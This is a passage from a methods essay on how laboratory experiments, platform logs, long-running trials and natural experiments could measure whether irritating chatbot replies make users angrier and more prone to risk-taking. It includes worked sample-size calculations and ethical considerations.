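The researchers publish their plan before collecting any data, as Lu and colleagues did for their replication. The plan specifies the main comparison (irritating versus neutral), the outcome (average pumps on balloons that don't burst), the sample size, and the rules for excluding participants.

Without an analysis plan, researchers have many ways to find a significant result. Suppose they could score the game by pumps, earnings or both combined, keep or drop outliers, and look at everyone, only men or only women. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 analyses. If the analyses were independent and anger had no effect, the chance that at least one would pass the 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. The real chance would be lower because the analyses overlap, but still far above 5%.

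Ferrer and colleagues faced a hard choice in their second experiment, which also included a modified balloon that inflated by itself until the player stopped it. Anger had no significant effect in that version, and they report the result only in a footnote because players had trouble with the controls. That may well be a good reason, but readers could judge it more easily if a plan had defined beforehand what would count as a failed task.

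### People who quit in anger

The people a chatbot irritates most may quit the experiment, which can hide the chatbot's effect. Suppose 1,000 people use a neutral chatbot and another 1,000 use an irritating one before playing a balloon-pumping game. Everyone in the neutral group pumps 22 times per balloon. In the irritating group, 900 people also pump 22 times, but 100 furious people would pump 30 times, raising the average to 22.8. If those 100 quit before the game, both groups average 22 and the measured difference disappears.

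*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), in which chatbots tried to reason with people who had posted toxic comments, illustrates the problem. Many participants quit. The researchers excluded conversations in which the person never answered the opening question, then found hostility in 29% of the remaining conversations in one wave and 11% in the next. These percentages therefore cover only people who were willing to talk. On such a measure, a chatbot that annoyed people so much that they left without replying could score better than one that provoked hostile replies.

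The model experiment therefore has a button for leaving the chat, which takes people straight to the balloons with no loss of pay. The researchers analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they left early. They also report how many people in each group used the button, since leaving is itself a sign of the chatbot's effect.

Some participants will still drop out. In Ferrer and colleagues' version of the game, a player can average anywhere from 0 to 64 pumps, so without further assumptions, each 1% of participants missing leaves up to 0.64 pumps of uncertainty in the group's average. That is about as large as the effect the experiment is meant to detect.

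### How many people it needs

If the irritating tone raises anger by d = 0.70, as blunt advice did in Cox and colleagues' experiment, a study needs only 32 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

Risk-taking is much harder. Ferrer and colleagues' pooled effect of anger on risk-taking was d = 0.17, and in the two experiments that measured anger in most participants, they had raised it by 3.16 and 1.72. Ludlage's rude chatbot raised anger by 1.04. If risk-taking rises in proportion to anger, the chatbot's effect on risk-taking should be between

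0.17 × 1.04 / 3.16 = 0.056 and 0.17 × 1.04 / 1.72 = 0.103.

With about 8 pumps for the standard deviation, as in the later balloon experiments, that is roughly half a pump to four-fifths of a pump per balloon. The number of people needed in each group, for 80% power, is

2 × (2.8 / 0.056)² ≈ 5,000 or 2 × (2.8 / 0.103)² ≈ 1,500.

Three groups would require between 4,500 and 15,000 people. Paying each person five dollars, including winnings, would cost between $22,500 and $75,000. This is a lot for a psychology department but not for a company that serves millions of users, and the film-clip experiment with 7,000 online participants shows that recruiting on this scale is practical.

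These figures depend on the estimate of 0.17, which can't be distinguished from zero. If the true value were 0.65, the top of the 95% interval, about 100 to 340 people per group would be enough. If it were zero, as the average for anger in *Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab* suggests, there would be no effect to detect at any sample size.

The other inputs are uncertain too:

- The 1.72 may be too low. The test statistic and the group averages in that experiment imply about 2.3, which would put the requirement at about 2,700 people per group.
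- The 1.04 is probably too high for this experiment, because Ludlage's chatbot also argued with people. With 0.70 in its place, the range becomes 3,300 to 11,000 per group.
- The German loss-of-control game gives a more hopeful answer. Scaling its results in the same way gives d = 0.29 and about 190 people per group, but some of that effect may have come from lost earnings.

Risk-taking may also not rise in proportion to anger. If anger affects risk-taking only above some threshold, and an ordinary chatbot provokes less anger than that, an experiment would find no effect even with 5,000 people per group.

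A null result would still be useful. With 5,000 people per group, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.04, or a third of a pump. A company could then say that this tone has at most a tiny average effect in this game, which none of the existing balloon experiments could establish.

Researchers can often use fewer participants if they measure behaviour beforehand and adjust for it, but that may not work here. In Ferrer and colleagues' first experiment, people's risk scores in the first block of five balloons correlated at only about 0.10 with their scores in the last two blocks. Adjusting for such a weak predictor would cut the required sample by about 1%. Having people play more balloons would average out more of the luck, but their anger may fade before the game is over.

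### Guesses, mixed feelings and fading anger

Participants may see through a study's disguise, so researchers usually ask them at the end what they thought the study was about. Fiori and Shuman dropped two of their 90 participants because the two seemed to have known the purpose from the start. Chierchia and colleagues found that their main result held when they excluded everyone who had voiced any suspicion. Reporting results both with and without suspicious participants is worthwhile, because an irritating chatbot may make more people suspicious than a neutral one, and excluding them would leave groups that are no longer comparable.

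People may also keep their suspicions to themselves. A stronger check is to tell a few hundred extra participants that the researchers expect irritated people to pump more. If they don't pump more than participants who used the same chatbot without being told this, guessing the hypothesis is unlikely to explain a difference between the main groups.

Anger also rarely occurs without other emotions. In Chierchia and colleagues' study, unfair criticism made people sadder than the fear condition did. In Ferrer and colleagues' second experiment, the anger induction also clearly raised sadness. They report no such increase in their third experiment, but average sadness there was about 4.2 on a nine-point scale for angry people and 2.0 for calm ones. The test statistic they give is also identical to the one for sadness before the induction, so it is probably a copying error.

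A developer who only wants to know how the tone affects users' choices can accept this mixture of emotions. To attribute the effect to anger in particular, a psychologist would have to compare the irritating chatbot with one that made people equally sad but not angry.

Researchers who worry that the emotion will fade often refresh it, as Ferrer and colleagues did with their reminder. Midway through the games, Chierchia and colleagues had people spend five minutes taking notes for the activity they were waiting for. Reminders make an effect easier to detect, but they can also make anger last longer than it would at home, so the model experiment leaves them out. Instead, it could have a random third of participants start the balloons at once, a third after ten minutes and a third after half an hour, though estimating the effect at each delay would again need a much larger sample.

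### Decisions that outlast the anger

Even anger that fades within minutes could matter later if people make a decision while it lasts. *The enduring impact of transient emotions on decision making* (Andrade and Ariely, 2009) tested this with 110 students, who believed they were doing four short, unrelated studies.

Some students watched a film scene in which a man smashes his firm's architectural models after an arrogant boss fires him. Others watched an episode of *Friends*. Both groups wrote about a similar experience of their own, then played the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split ten dollars and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The researchers secretly limited proposers to two splits, and nearly all chose to keep $7.50 and offer $2.50. Among the 51 students offered $2.50, 73% of the angry ones rejected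 it, compared with 40% of the happy ones.

Everyone then spent about 20 minutes on a dull task with neutral pictures. Average anger on a nine-point scale went from 5.2 to 2.8 in the angry group and from 1.3 to 3.1 in the happy group, leaving no clear difference between them. The students who had received the stingy offer then switched roles and proposed a split to someone new. Those from the angry group kept $5.80 on average, and those from the happy group kept $6.50. In a final game, where the other player had to accept any offer, they kept $7.00 and $8.00 respectively, although that difference was less certain (p = 0.08).

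Andrade and Ariely think people remembered their earlier choice and acted consistently with it. Someone who has just turned down $2.50 on principle may conclude that they care about fairness. In support of this, a student's first decision strongly predicted the later offer, and once the analysis included that decision, the film made no clear difference. But the students themselves chose whether to accept the first offer, and people who dislike unfairness would tend both to reject an unfair offer and to make a fair one, whichever film they had seen.

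The experiment had no calm group, so the difference between the happy and angry groups may be due as much to happiness making people more selfish as to anger making them fairer. It also had no risk task, and the lasting effect was kinder behaviour towards strangers, which is not the kind of harm safety tests are meant to detect.

Still, a similar process could plausibly affect risk. The returns customer might open a trading account while angry and still be trading a week later, when calm, because they now think of themselves as a trader. The model experiment could test this by having a random half of each group play the balloon game right after the chat, and having everyone play it the next day. If people who had used the irritating chatbot took more risks on the second day only when they had also played while angry, their earlier choices would explain the effect. Andrade and Ariely cite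 a similar result, in which a mood affected people's later judgements of an object only if they had evaluated it while in that mood.

### Carryover from a news report

Most of what upsets people is unlike a film scene chosen to produce a single emotion. In *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?* (2025), Masters, Lloyd and Starmer tested whether a messier, more realistic stimulus would also affect unrelated decisions. They randomly assigned 186 students in Nottingham to watch a documentary about the Great Barrier Reef, a frightening scene from *The Shining*, or real news reports about BSE, the cattle disease that caused a food scare in the 1990s after scientists linked it to a fatal brain disease in humans.

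Each student then valued two lotteries that paid either £12 or nothing. In one, they drew a disc from a bag with ten red and ten blue discs. In the other, they didn't know the mix of colours. For each lottery, they made 25 choices between playing it and taking a guaranteed sum that rose with each choice, and one choice was carried out for real. The point at which they switched to the guaranteed sum showed roughly what the lottery was worth to them, and a lower value meant more caution.

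Taking everyone together, the horror scene had no clear effect. The news reports lowered the value of the lottery with known odds by 48 pence (p = 0.074) and of the one with unknown odds by 59 pence (p = 0.034). The results for men and women, compared with people of the same sex who had watched the reef documentary, looked quite different:

| | Known odds | Unknown odds |
|---|---|---|
| Men, horror scene | −£0.49 (p = 0.179) | −£0.76 (p = 0.043) |
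| Men, news reports | −£0.91 (p = 0.030) | −£1.18 (p = 0.006) |
| Women, horror scene | +£0.04 (p = 0.897) | −£0.30 (p = 0.373) |
| Women, news reports | −£0.10 (p = 0.770) | −£0.11 (p = 0.756) |

Masters and colleagues conclude that only men were susceptible. This matches their table, but an unclear result for women doesn't by itself show that women differ from men. Their direct test of the difference between men and women gave a clear result for the news reports with unknown odds, a borderline result with known odds, and an unclear result for the horror scene. The reported group sizes and percentages also imply that only about 24 men watched the reef documentary, so a few unusually bold men in that group would have made both other male groups look cautious. *Does gender moderate the influence of emotions on risk-taking?* (Marini, 2022) pooled individual data from studies that used this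 kind of price list and found that gender made no difference to the effect of emotions. The men-only result therefore needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Masters and colleagues had expected the news footage to anger people, but anger rose by only 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 8. The footage did increase disgust, fear and general unpleasantness, and people became more cautious. The experiment therefore doesn't test the effect of anger. It is some evidence that a mixture of bad feelings from real events can carry over into an unrelated choice about money, at least among students who watch the footage in a darkened laboratory.

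It also casts doubt on the sample-size calculation. The horror scene raised fear by 2.19 points and the news raised it by only 0.96, yet the news changed people's choices more. No measured emotion explained the effect of the news on men. After the horror scene, a loss of relaxed, pleasant feelings seemed to explain men's caution, while fear didn't. Masters and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and they tested so many emotions that one link could easily be chance. But if risk-taking doesn't rise and fall with the emotion that the researchers set out to produce, scaling an effect by the amount of anger could give an estimate that is far too high or far too low.

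The students earned an average of £9.48 for about an hour. Small sums are standard, and people in most such experiments gamble with money the researchers have just given them rather than their own savings. Someone trading with their rent money may behave differently, although *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* found that financial consequences made no difference. Recruiting online would bring in more people over 30, but also regular survey-takers, who have probably used many strange chatbots and may be less easily annoyed.

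### The ethics of making people angry

The researchers can't tell participants beforehand that the study tests whether being annoyed by a chatbot makes people gamble more. They can say in the consent form that some versions of the assistant may be frustrating, that the session includes a game of chance, and that anyone can stop without losing pay. The warning might soften the anger a little, but everyone reads it, so the groups remain comparable.

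Researchers can hide the link between the tasks without lying. Masters and colleagues paid students separately for the film and the lotteries and collected the papers from one before starting the other, but never told them that the two were independent. Andrade and Ariely gave a false reason for combining their studies. Avoiding the lie seems preferable if it works nearly as well, which a small pilot could check.

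Afterwards, participants should learn that the researchers wrote the irritating replies in advance and that the replies had nothing to do with them personally. Chierchia and colleagues fully debriefed their participants, which is important when someone has just read unfair criticism of a personal essay. People who quit should get the same explanation, by message if necessary, because they may need it most. Everyone should be able to withdraw their data once they know the study's purpose. Researchers should also try to ensure that nobody leaves angrier than they arrived. The session could end with the calming chatbot and a final question about anger, and anyone whose rating is still high could be advised not to drive yet.

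Chierchia and colleagues invited only adults with no history of cognitive, psychiatric or neurological disorder. A test that ends in gambling should also exclude people with a gambling problem. These exclusions protect people who may be most at risk, but they also prevent the experiment from showing how the chatbot affects them, so finding little harm on average in healthy volunteers is weak evidence about a user in a crisis.

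Larger experiments raise an ethical problem because they are more likely to cause a rare, severe reaction. If one person in 10,000 reacts very badly to an irritating chatbot, an experiment that exposes 32 people to it will almost certainly miss this, while one that exposes 5,000 has about a 39% chance of causing at least one such reaction. The researchers could limit this risk by starting with about 100 people per group and continuing only if the tone raises anger and nobody has been seriously distressed. They could also use replies no harsher than those real products already give, since that is the level of irritation developers need to know about.

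Some later risks should never be part of such an experiment. Researchers can let an angry person drive a simulator or lose the three dollars they have just earned, but they shouldn't put that person in a real car, have them trade their own savings, offer them alcohol, or provoke a patient just before a decision about treatment. They also shouldn't deliberately anger anyone to see whether they will hurt themselves or somebody else. Researchers have to study these outcomes in people whose anger they didn't cause.

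## What field studies add and how they compare with the laboratory

People use chatbots when they are ill, tired or about to drive, conditions that a laboratory can't safely recreate. A field study follows people in ordinary life, through a company's logs, repeated questionnaires or official records such as police reports. It can cover serious outcomes and run for years. Many field studies lack random assignment, though, so it is hard to tell whether the chatbot changed its users or whether they already differed from people who don't use it.

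### Records of ordinary use

Alongside their 28-day trial, Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers on over 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

A few people accounted for much of the emotional conversation. Among about 6,000 power users who mainly used English, most people rarely or never triggered a given classifier, but a small number triggered it in more than half of their conversations. A platform-wide average would hide these people. Over three months, most power users' conversations stayed about as emotional or became less so, while a small group's became more emotional. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model or events in people's lives caused the increase.

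The same project also contains an unusually clear case of *self-selection*, in which people choose their own condition and the choice depends on what they are like. On the platform, most classifiers flagged voice conversations between 3 and 10 times as often as text ones. In the trial, which assigned voice at random, the researchers found no clear evidence that talking aloud makes people more emotional, and the classifiers for the chatbot's own messages flagged text more often than voice. Phang and colleagues think that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

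A shop could misread customers' anger in the same way. If customers who pick a "quick answers" mode write angrier messages than customers who pick a "friendly" one, the quick answers may be annoying them, or impatient people may be more likely to pick that mode. Collecting more logs won't show which explanation is right, because a larger sample only makes the estimate of the difference more precise.

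Surveys add another layer of selection. The ChatGPT survey was a pop-up on the website that people could ignore, although Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. Someone who has just left a chat angry seems unlikely to come back and rate eleven statements. Neither logs nor pop-ups record how people feel later, when they are away from the chat.

### Trials that last for weeks

The trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined random assignment with everyday use. Participants used a ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day and received $100 if they finished. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three kinds of topic (personal, practical or their own choice), which made nine groups of about 109 people.

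The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use, according to Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. With about 327 people in each of the three modes, a simple comparison between two modes could reliably detect an effect of

d = 2.8 × √(2 / 327) = 0.22

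or more, and adjusting for people's starting scores would improve on that somewhat. So a large effect of the voice is unlikely, but a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. None of the four outcomes was anger.

Phang and colleagues' earlier account of the same trial was more favourable to voice, reporting less loneliness and dependence among voice users after controlling for how long people had used the chatbot. This adjustment is risky because people decided how long to chat after the researchers had assigned them a mode. Suppose an engaging voice keeps fairly lonely people talking for an hour a day, while text keeps only the loneliest talking that long. Among people who chat for an hour a day, voice users would then be less lonely than text users even if voice had helped nobody.

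Trial participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their assigned condition. The correlation between time spent and change in social contact was −0.217, so time accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. Because participants chose how long to chat, this correlation doesn't show that long chats isolate people. Those who had less social contact at the start also tended to use the chatbot more, though only slightly (a correlation of −0.09). Events during the month could also affect both chatbot use and social contact. For example, a participant whose flatmate moves out in the second week will probably see fewer people and chat more, even if the chatbot has no effect.

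Researchers could test whether spending more time with an AI makes people lonelier by asking a random half of participants to stop after ten minutes a day and letting the rest use it freely. They would then compare the two groups as assigned, including people who ignored the instruction. If both groups became equally lonely despite a large gap in use, the extra time was probably not the cause.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants ended the month less lonely but with less social contact, and we can't say whether ChatGPT caused either change. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), researchers gave the wellbeing app Flourish to some students and compared them with a control group. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, though it fell faster among students with the app. Without the control group, the whole fall would have looked like an effect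 of the app. The benefits to mood were mainly in pleasant feelings. The researchers averaged anger, depression and anxiety into one negative score, so a fall in anxiety could have masked a rise in anger.

### One conversation and a month of follow-up

A study can follow users for a long time without having them chat for a month. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) assigned 254 adults either to a single chatbot conversation of about 20 minutes or to questionnaires only. The chatbot, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked about the breakup, looked for a painful belief such as "I'm not good enough", and helped the person question it.

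| Average fall in breakup distress | After 7 days | After about a month |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 9.23 points | 9.84 points |
| Questionnaires only | 3.68 points | 7.26 points |
| Difference as d | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The advantage shrank mainly because the control group caught up. People who had used the chatbot kept their improvement, but most of the benefit they had gained by the first week seems to have been an earlier recovery, one that would have happened anyway. This reading is approximate because the people who answered at a month weren't all the same people who had answered at a week. Recovering several weeks sooner is still worthwhile. By the same logic, a chatbot that upset someone might do real but temporary harm, which would look either serious or negligible in a study with one follow-up, depending on the date.

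Because it had a control group, this study is better evidence than Li and Shih's anger experiment, in which everybody chatted. But it can't show that the questioning of beliefs caused the difference between the groups. Twenty minutes with a sympathetic listener might have helped as much, and only the chatbot group saw their answers turned into a "breakup recovery score". Participants also knew whether they had received the treatment, so demand effects could account for part of the difference.

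Long studies lose many of their participants. In the breakup trial, 171 of the 254 participants responded after a week. OpenAI and MIT recruited 2,539 people for their study, and 981 finished. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which links sustained use of AI companions to lower wellbeing, followed users of the companion platform Character.AI for about a year, and 439 of its original 1,182 participants came back.

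As in the laboratory, the results will look too good if the people a chatbot upsets are the most likely to drop out. *Living with AI Companions* used a Heckman correction, which models who returns and adjusts the results accordingly. The correction can help, but it depends on assumptions about the people who did not return.

### Experiments on real platforms

Researchers can go where people already are instead of recruiting them and giving them a chatbot. *Taming Toxic Talk* invited Reddit users whose comments moderators had removed and Perspective had scored as toxic to discuss their behaviour with a chatbot. The 893 people who agreed were not paid, and a random control group of them had no conversation.

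Many of the conversations went well, and some people expressed remorse or asked how to argue more politely. In a second wave with a gentler opening, 34% of conversations included some self-reflection. Yet over the following four weeks, the researchers found no significant difference from the control group in how toxic people's comments were, how often moderators removed them, or how much people posted. Most laboratory studies end when the chat does, so a typical one might have reported a success.

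The chatbots also annoyed some people, who found them condescending. One asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" If such irritation affected later arguments, the effect was too rare or too weak to show up in the averages. The researchers measured the chatbots' effect on behaviour but not the feelings in between, so they can't say how angry people were or for how long.

Facebook's emotional contagion experiment, published in 2014, was far larger, with 689,003 people. For a week, the company hid some positive posts from some users' feeds and some negative posts from others'. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words in their own, by about a tenth of a percentage point, and slightly more negative ones. No effect was larger than d = 0.02. Reliably detecting an effect that small takes 39,200 people per group, more than most psychology departments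 can recruit. The experiment measured words rather than feelings, though, and someone whose feed turns gloomy may tone down their own cheerful news out of tact.

In a 2025 experiment on X, researchers used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days. The extension moved posts that expressed hostility to political opponents up for some people and down for others. This shifted how warmly people felt towards the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more of the hostile posts reported more anger and sadness. The posts came from other users, not a model, but the method would also work for chatbots. An extension could soften or sharpen a chatbot's replies before the user sees them, then ask soon afterwards how the user feels.

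### Football losses and family violence

To study the gravest outcomes, researchers have to rely on upsetting events they did not cause. Card and Dahl (2010), in *Family Violence and Football*, used defeats of local American football teams. They used the betting market's prediction for each game to identify unexpected defeats. Teams favoured by four points or more lost 28% of the time, and which of these games they lost was close to chance. Violence on Sundays when the favourite lost can therefore be compared with violence on Sundays when it won, almost as if the defeats had been randomly assigned. Comparing fans of good teams with fans of bad ones would show little, because they may differ in many other ways.

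Their model makes the emotional blow depend on expectations. If p is the predicted chance of a win, the risk that an argument turns violent is

h₀ + αp after a loss, and h₀ − β(1 − p) after a win,

where h₀ is the usual risk and α and β measure how strongly people react to bad and good news. A defeat adds 0.8α when the team had an 80% chance of winning and only 0.3α when it had a 30% chance. The same idea would predict that a customer whom the shop had promised a refund reacts worse to a refusal than one who never expected the money.

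Card and Dahl matched 866 Sunday NFL games by six teams to reports from 763 police agencies between 1995 and 2006. Unexpected defeats raised reported violence by men against wives and girlfriends at home by about 10%. Neither unexpected wins nor defeats in games that bookmakers had expected to be close had a clear effect.

The timing is good evidence that the result of the game caused the increase. After games that started at 1 pm, violence rose between 3 and 6 pm, and after games that started at 4 pm, it rose between 6 and 9 pm. The increase was also larger when the opponent was a traditional rival (20%, against 8% for other games). Only about 24% of households watched a typical game, so the effect on those households may have been much larger than 10%. If violence rose only in those households, and their usual rate was average, the increase there was roughly 10 / 0.24, or 42%.

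However, nobody measured how angry the fans were, and drinking or money may have contributed to the violence. Police listed alcohol or drugs in about 20% of the incidents. *‘Family Violence and Football’ at 15* (Collins, 2026) summarises a later study in which unexpected defeats raised violence by about 10% in states that had legalised sports betting and had no effect in the others. Legal online betting came after the years that Card and Dahl studied, so it can't easily explain their result, but betting losses create the same ambiguity as the returns customer's missing 90 dollars.

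Collins also repeated the main analysis on data from 2000 to 2024, covering 16 teams and 2,789 police agencies, and found no significant effect of unexpected defeats. When the analysis included only states from the original study, two simpler models showed an increase, but the full model didn't. Taken at face value, this suggests that the effect has faded or was limited to certain places.

However, the new result may rest on a faulty measure of unexpected defeats. In Collins's data, the local team was the favourite on 24.8% of the days, yet 18.8% of the days count as unexpected defeats. That would mean favourites lost 76% of their games, compared with 28% in Card and Dahl's data. The 18.8% is unlikely to be a misprint, because Collins repeats it in the text, rounded, and uses it to calculate the number of cases. If the variable doesn't identify unexpected defeats correctly, the analysis doesn't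 measure their effect. An emotional shock probably did raise family violence in the original states and years, but whether it still does is unsettled.

### Visible emotion before a crash

The most direct evidence on emotion and driving comes from cameras in people's own cars. Dingus and colleagues' 2016 study used recordings from more than 3,500 drivers aged 16 to 98 and analyzed 905 crashes that caused injury or damage. The researchers compared the 20 seconds before each crash with stretches of ordinary driving, according to NEJM Clinician's review. Driving in certain visibly emotional states raised the risk of a crash nearly tenfold, and using a handheld phone raised it nearly fourfold, as a co-author reports in TheScienceBreaker's *Distractions and emotions key factors in vehicle collisions*.

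These are real crashes, which no experiment on anger can offer. But the tenfold figure combines emotional states, so it doesn't isolate the effect of anger. Whatever upsets a driver can also contribute to a crash. Someone quarrelling with a passenger is upset and also looking away from the road, and some drivers may already have been upset by the traffic that was about to cause the crash. A driver who is quietly furious at a chatbot might not look emotional on camera.

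A large relative risk can also account for few crashes if the state is rare. The reviewer gives figures for emotion, drowsiness and suspected alcohol or drug use combined: they appeared in 1.92% of ordinary driving and raised the risk 5.2 times. If the whole link were causal, the share of crashes they explain would be

0.0192 × (5.2 − 1) / [1 + 0.0192 × (5.2 − 1)] = 7.5%,

and emotion alone would account for only part of that.

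A laboratory study of nearly the same question has the opposite strengths. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Angry Drivers Take Risky Decisions*, had students imagine approaching a yellow light at 45 miles an hour and choose whether to go or stop. After 100 choices, the students played a gambling game rigged so that they kept losing, which raised their average anger from 1.96 to 4.88 on a seven-point scale. They took the riskier option in about 35% of the 20 choices just before the game and about 55% of the 20 just after it.

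In this study, the researchers knew what had made people angry and when. But every student made the calm choices first, and there was no separate group that stayed calm, so the effect of anger can't be separated from the effects of a break, boredom or a run of losses. The researchers also dropped four of the 28 students for not getting angry enough. The riskier option was no worse on average, and nobody could be hurt. In one pair of options, stopping had an even chance of wasting 15 seconds or saving 10, while going had a 10% chance of wasting 115 seconds and a 90% chance of saving 10, so both lost an average of 2.5 seconds.

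Both the camera study and the yellow-light experiment found that emotion goes with danger on the road. Their weaknesses differ, so together they are more convincing than either alone. But no driver in either study was upset by a chatbot, so the studies don't test the link between chatbot output and emotion, which matters for a safety test.

### How many people a rare harm needs

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people who use a chatbot on a given day later have a car accident, and that a ruder version would raise this by a tenth, to 1.1 in 10,000. If 100 million people used the ruder version for one day, it would cause 1,000 extra accidents. In a study with 10,000 people in each group, the expected number of accidents would be 1 with the original version and 1.1 with the ruder one.

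To detect a difference between two rare rates with 80% power, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 2.8² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²
 = 7.84 × 0.00021 / 0.00001²
 ≈ 16.5 million.

The groups have to be this large because most accidents have other causes. With 16.5 million people per group, about 1,650 would have had an accident anyway, and the extra 165 have to be distinguishable from chance variation in that total.

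The study must be even larger if the rudeness affects only some people. If 5% of users get angry enough for their risk to rise by a tenth and the other 95% are unaffected, the overall rate rises by only half a percent, and the study needs about 6.3 billion people per group. If researchers could identify the vulnerable 5% beforehand and study only them, they would again need 16.5 million per group. This is a practical reason to follow up Phang and colleagues' finding that emotional use is concentrated in a small group.

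Card and Dahl studied a real outcome of this kind. The police agencies in their data recorded 1.28 incidents of partner violence per 100,000 people on a typical Sunday. By the formula above, reliably detecting a 10% increase takes about 130 million person-days in each condition. Police reports can supply that many because they cover whole populations and have already been collected. There are also records of which people had just argued with a chatbot, but only the company holds them.

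Researchers can also study a more common event that leads to the rare harm. Hard braking, which a phone can register, happens much more often than crashing. If 2% of users brake hard on the way home and the ruder chatbot raises that to 2.2%, about 82,000 people per group are enough to detect the increase. The smaller sample is useful only if whatever raises hard braking also raises crashes, and researchers would need separate evidence for that.

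### Consent, privacy and control of the data

Facebook users had agreed to the company's general terms, but nobody asked them whether they wanted to be in an experiment on their emotions, and the journal that published the experiment later printed an expression of concern about this. One defence, which has some merit, is that companies change what people see all the time, and a company that tests a change and publishes the result behaves better than one that just makes the change. But part of this experiment removed cheerful posts to see whether people would become gloomier, whereas an ordinary change is meant to improve the product.

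Phang and colleagues got most of their platform data from people who were simply using ChatGPT, but they changed the model's personality only for the trial's volunteers, because they think a company should tell users about any experiment on emotional wellbeing and let them opt in. For the platform data, they had software label the conversations and kept only the labels, without anyone reading the text.

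Both protections limit the research. If nobody may read the conversations, researchers can't check whether a flagged user was upset or joking. Requiring consent also makes the sample self-selected. Only about 12% of the invited Reddit users agreed to take part. The rate was 20% when the invitation mentioned the person's removed comment and 9% when it referred more generally to how they used Reddit, so the wording of a consent request can change who ends up in the study.

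The other difficulty is getting access to platforms and their data. The Reddit researchers had to approach the moderators of 58 communities to get permission from seven, and the researchers who reordered feeds on X used a browser extension so that they didn't need the company's cooperation. The police data are public, so Collins could re-examine a famous finding and readers can question his version. OpenAI has published its classifiers' instructions, so anyone can apply the method to other conversations, but outsiders can't rerun it on the 3 million conversations that produced the results.

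Companies that control the data do sometimes publish unfavorable results, as OpenAI did when it reported a link between heavy use and worse outcomes. But outsiders can't know which other analyses a company has run. It would help if companies registered studies of emotional effects before running them, as researchers did for the trial, and let independent researchers check the data in a secure system. Linking chat logs to crash or police records would be the most informative step but also the most intrusive, and I expect more than a few people would object unless they had volunteered.

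### Laboratory and field side by side

| | Laboratory experiment | Logs and surveys | Trial lasting weeks | Natural experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal inference | Strong for the output, weaker for the emotion | Weak, because users choose what they use | Strong for the assigned version, weak for hours of use | Good if the event is close to random |
| Realism | Staged chat, small stakes | People's own conversations | Ordinary life, often with set tasks | Real events and real behaviour |
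| Duration | Usually about an hour | Months or years | Weeks or months, with many dropouts | Hours to decades |
| Worst outcome it can cover | Losing a few dollars | Distress that people express in the chat | Lasting loneliness or distress | Crashes and assaults |
| Cost | Thousands of dollars or more | Low for the company | $98,100 in payments for the 981 finishers of the ChatGPT trial | Low if the records are public |
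| Main ethical problem | Researchers cause the anger | Users may not know about the study | People may get worse during it | Privacy of the records |

The laboratory has less of an advantage in causal inference than it seems to, because a trial on a real platform can randomise outputs just as well, and both have difficulty showing that anger caused the behaviour that followed. The laboratory's main advantage is a clean comparison at low cost. Researchers can keep the facts in a reply fixed, ask about anger at the right moment and give everyone the same risky choice afterwards.

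Field studies are better at showing whether an effect matters. A difference of half a pump on a virtual balloon has no obvious meaning for road safety, while a 10% rise in police reports does. But a null result in the field is harder to interpret. The Reddit chatbots may have had no effect, or they may have affected a few people too slightly to detect in a sample of 893.

### Using the methods in sequence

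A shop worried about its returns chatbot could start with the chat logs. Suppose 4% of customers receive the same refusal three times or more, and their messages get shorter and ruder each time. The shop would then have a specific situation to test, but it wouldn't have established that the repetition makes customers angry, because stubborn customers may both ask again and write rudely.

In the laboratory, researchers could then have the system repeatedly refuse some participants and transfer others to a human after the second refusal. They would measure anger, the risks people take afterwards, and how long both effects last. If the anger is gone within half an hour, a later field study needs to examine only that half hour, much as Card and Dahl looked for violence in the hours around the end of a game. If even a large experiment shows no anger, the shop can skip the field study.

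Next, the shop could offer the transfer to a random half of the customers who agree to take part. This is easier to defend than randomly exposing customers to insults, because those not offered the transfer get the service they would have had anyway. It also tests whether the remedy works, which is what the shop wants to know.

The size of this trial depends heavily on when customers are randomised. Say the transfer lowers anger by 20 points among the 4% who would otherwise get stuck, and does nothing for anyone else. If the shop randomises all customers, the average effect is 0.8 points. With a standard deviation of 30, d is about 0.027, and the shop needs about 22,000 people per group. If it randomises customers only when they have received a second refusal and are about to get a third, d is 20 / 30, or 0.67, and it needs about 36 people per group. A trial of that size can measure only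 anger. To measure hard braking or impulsive trades, the shop would have to keep the trial running among the same customers for much longer.

The last outcomes are crashes and violence, which the shop would need partners to study. If several large companies introduced the transfer in different regions on randomly chosen dates, researchers could compare accident records between regions that had it and regions still waiting, without seeing any conversations. The comparison would be weak for one shop, whose customers are a tiny part of any region's traffic, but stronger for an assistant that most drivers use.

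Field evidence can also come first. If police or doctors notice a cluster of incidents after a model update, researchers can check the logs for what changed and test milder versions of the suspect replies on volunteers in the laboratory. The cluster may be due to chance, and people report more incidents after seeing a few in the news, so the laboratory result would help researchers decide whether there is a real effect.

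## Simulated users and automated benchmarks

A developer may have only a few days to choose which of five versions of a chatbot to release. Recruiting a few thousand people to try all five would take longer than that, and some versions may be too harmful to try on anyone. One alternative is an overnight test in which a second language model plays the person, as a *simulated user*.

### How a simulated test works

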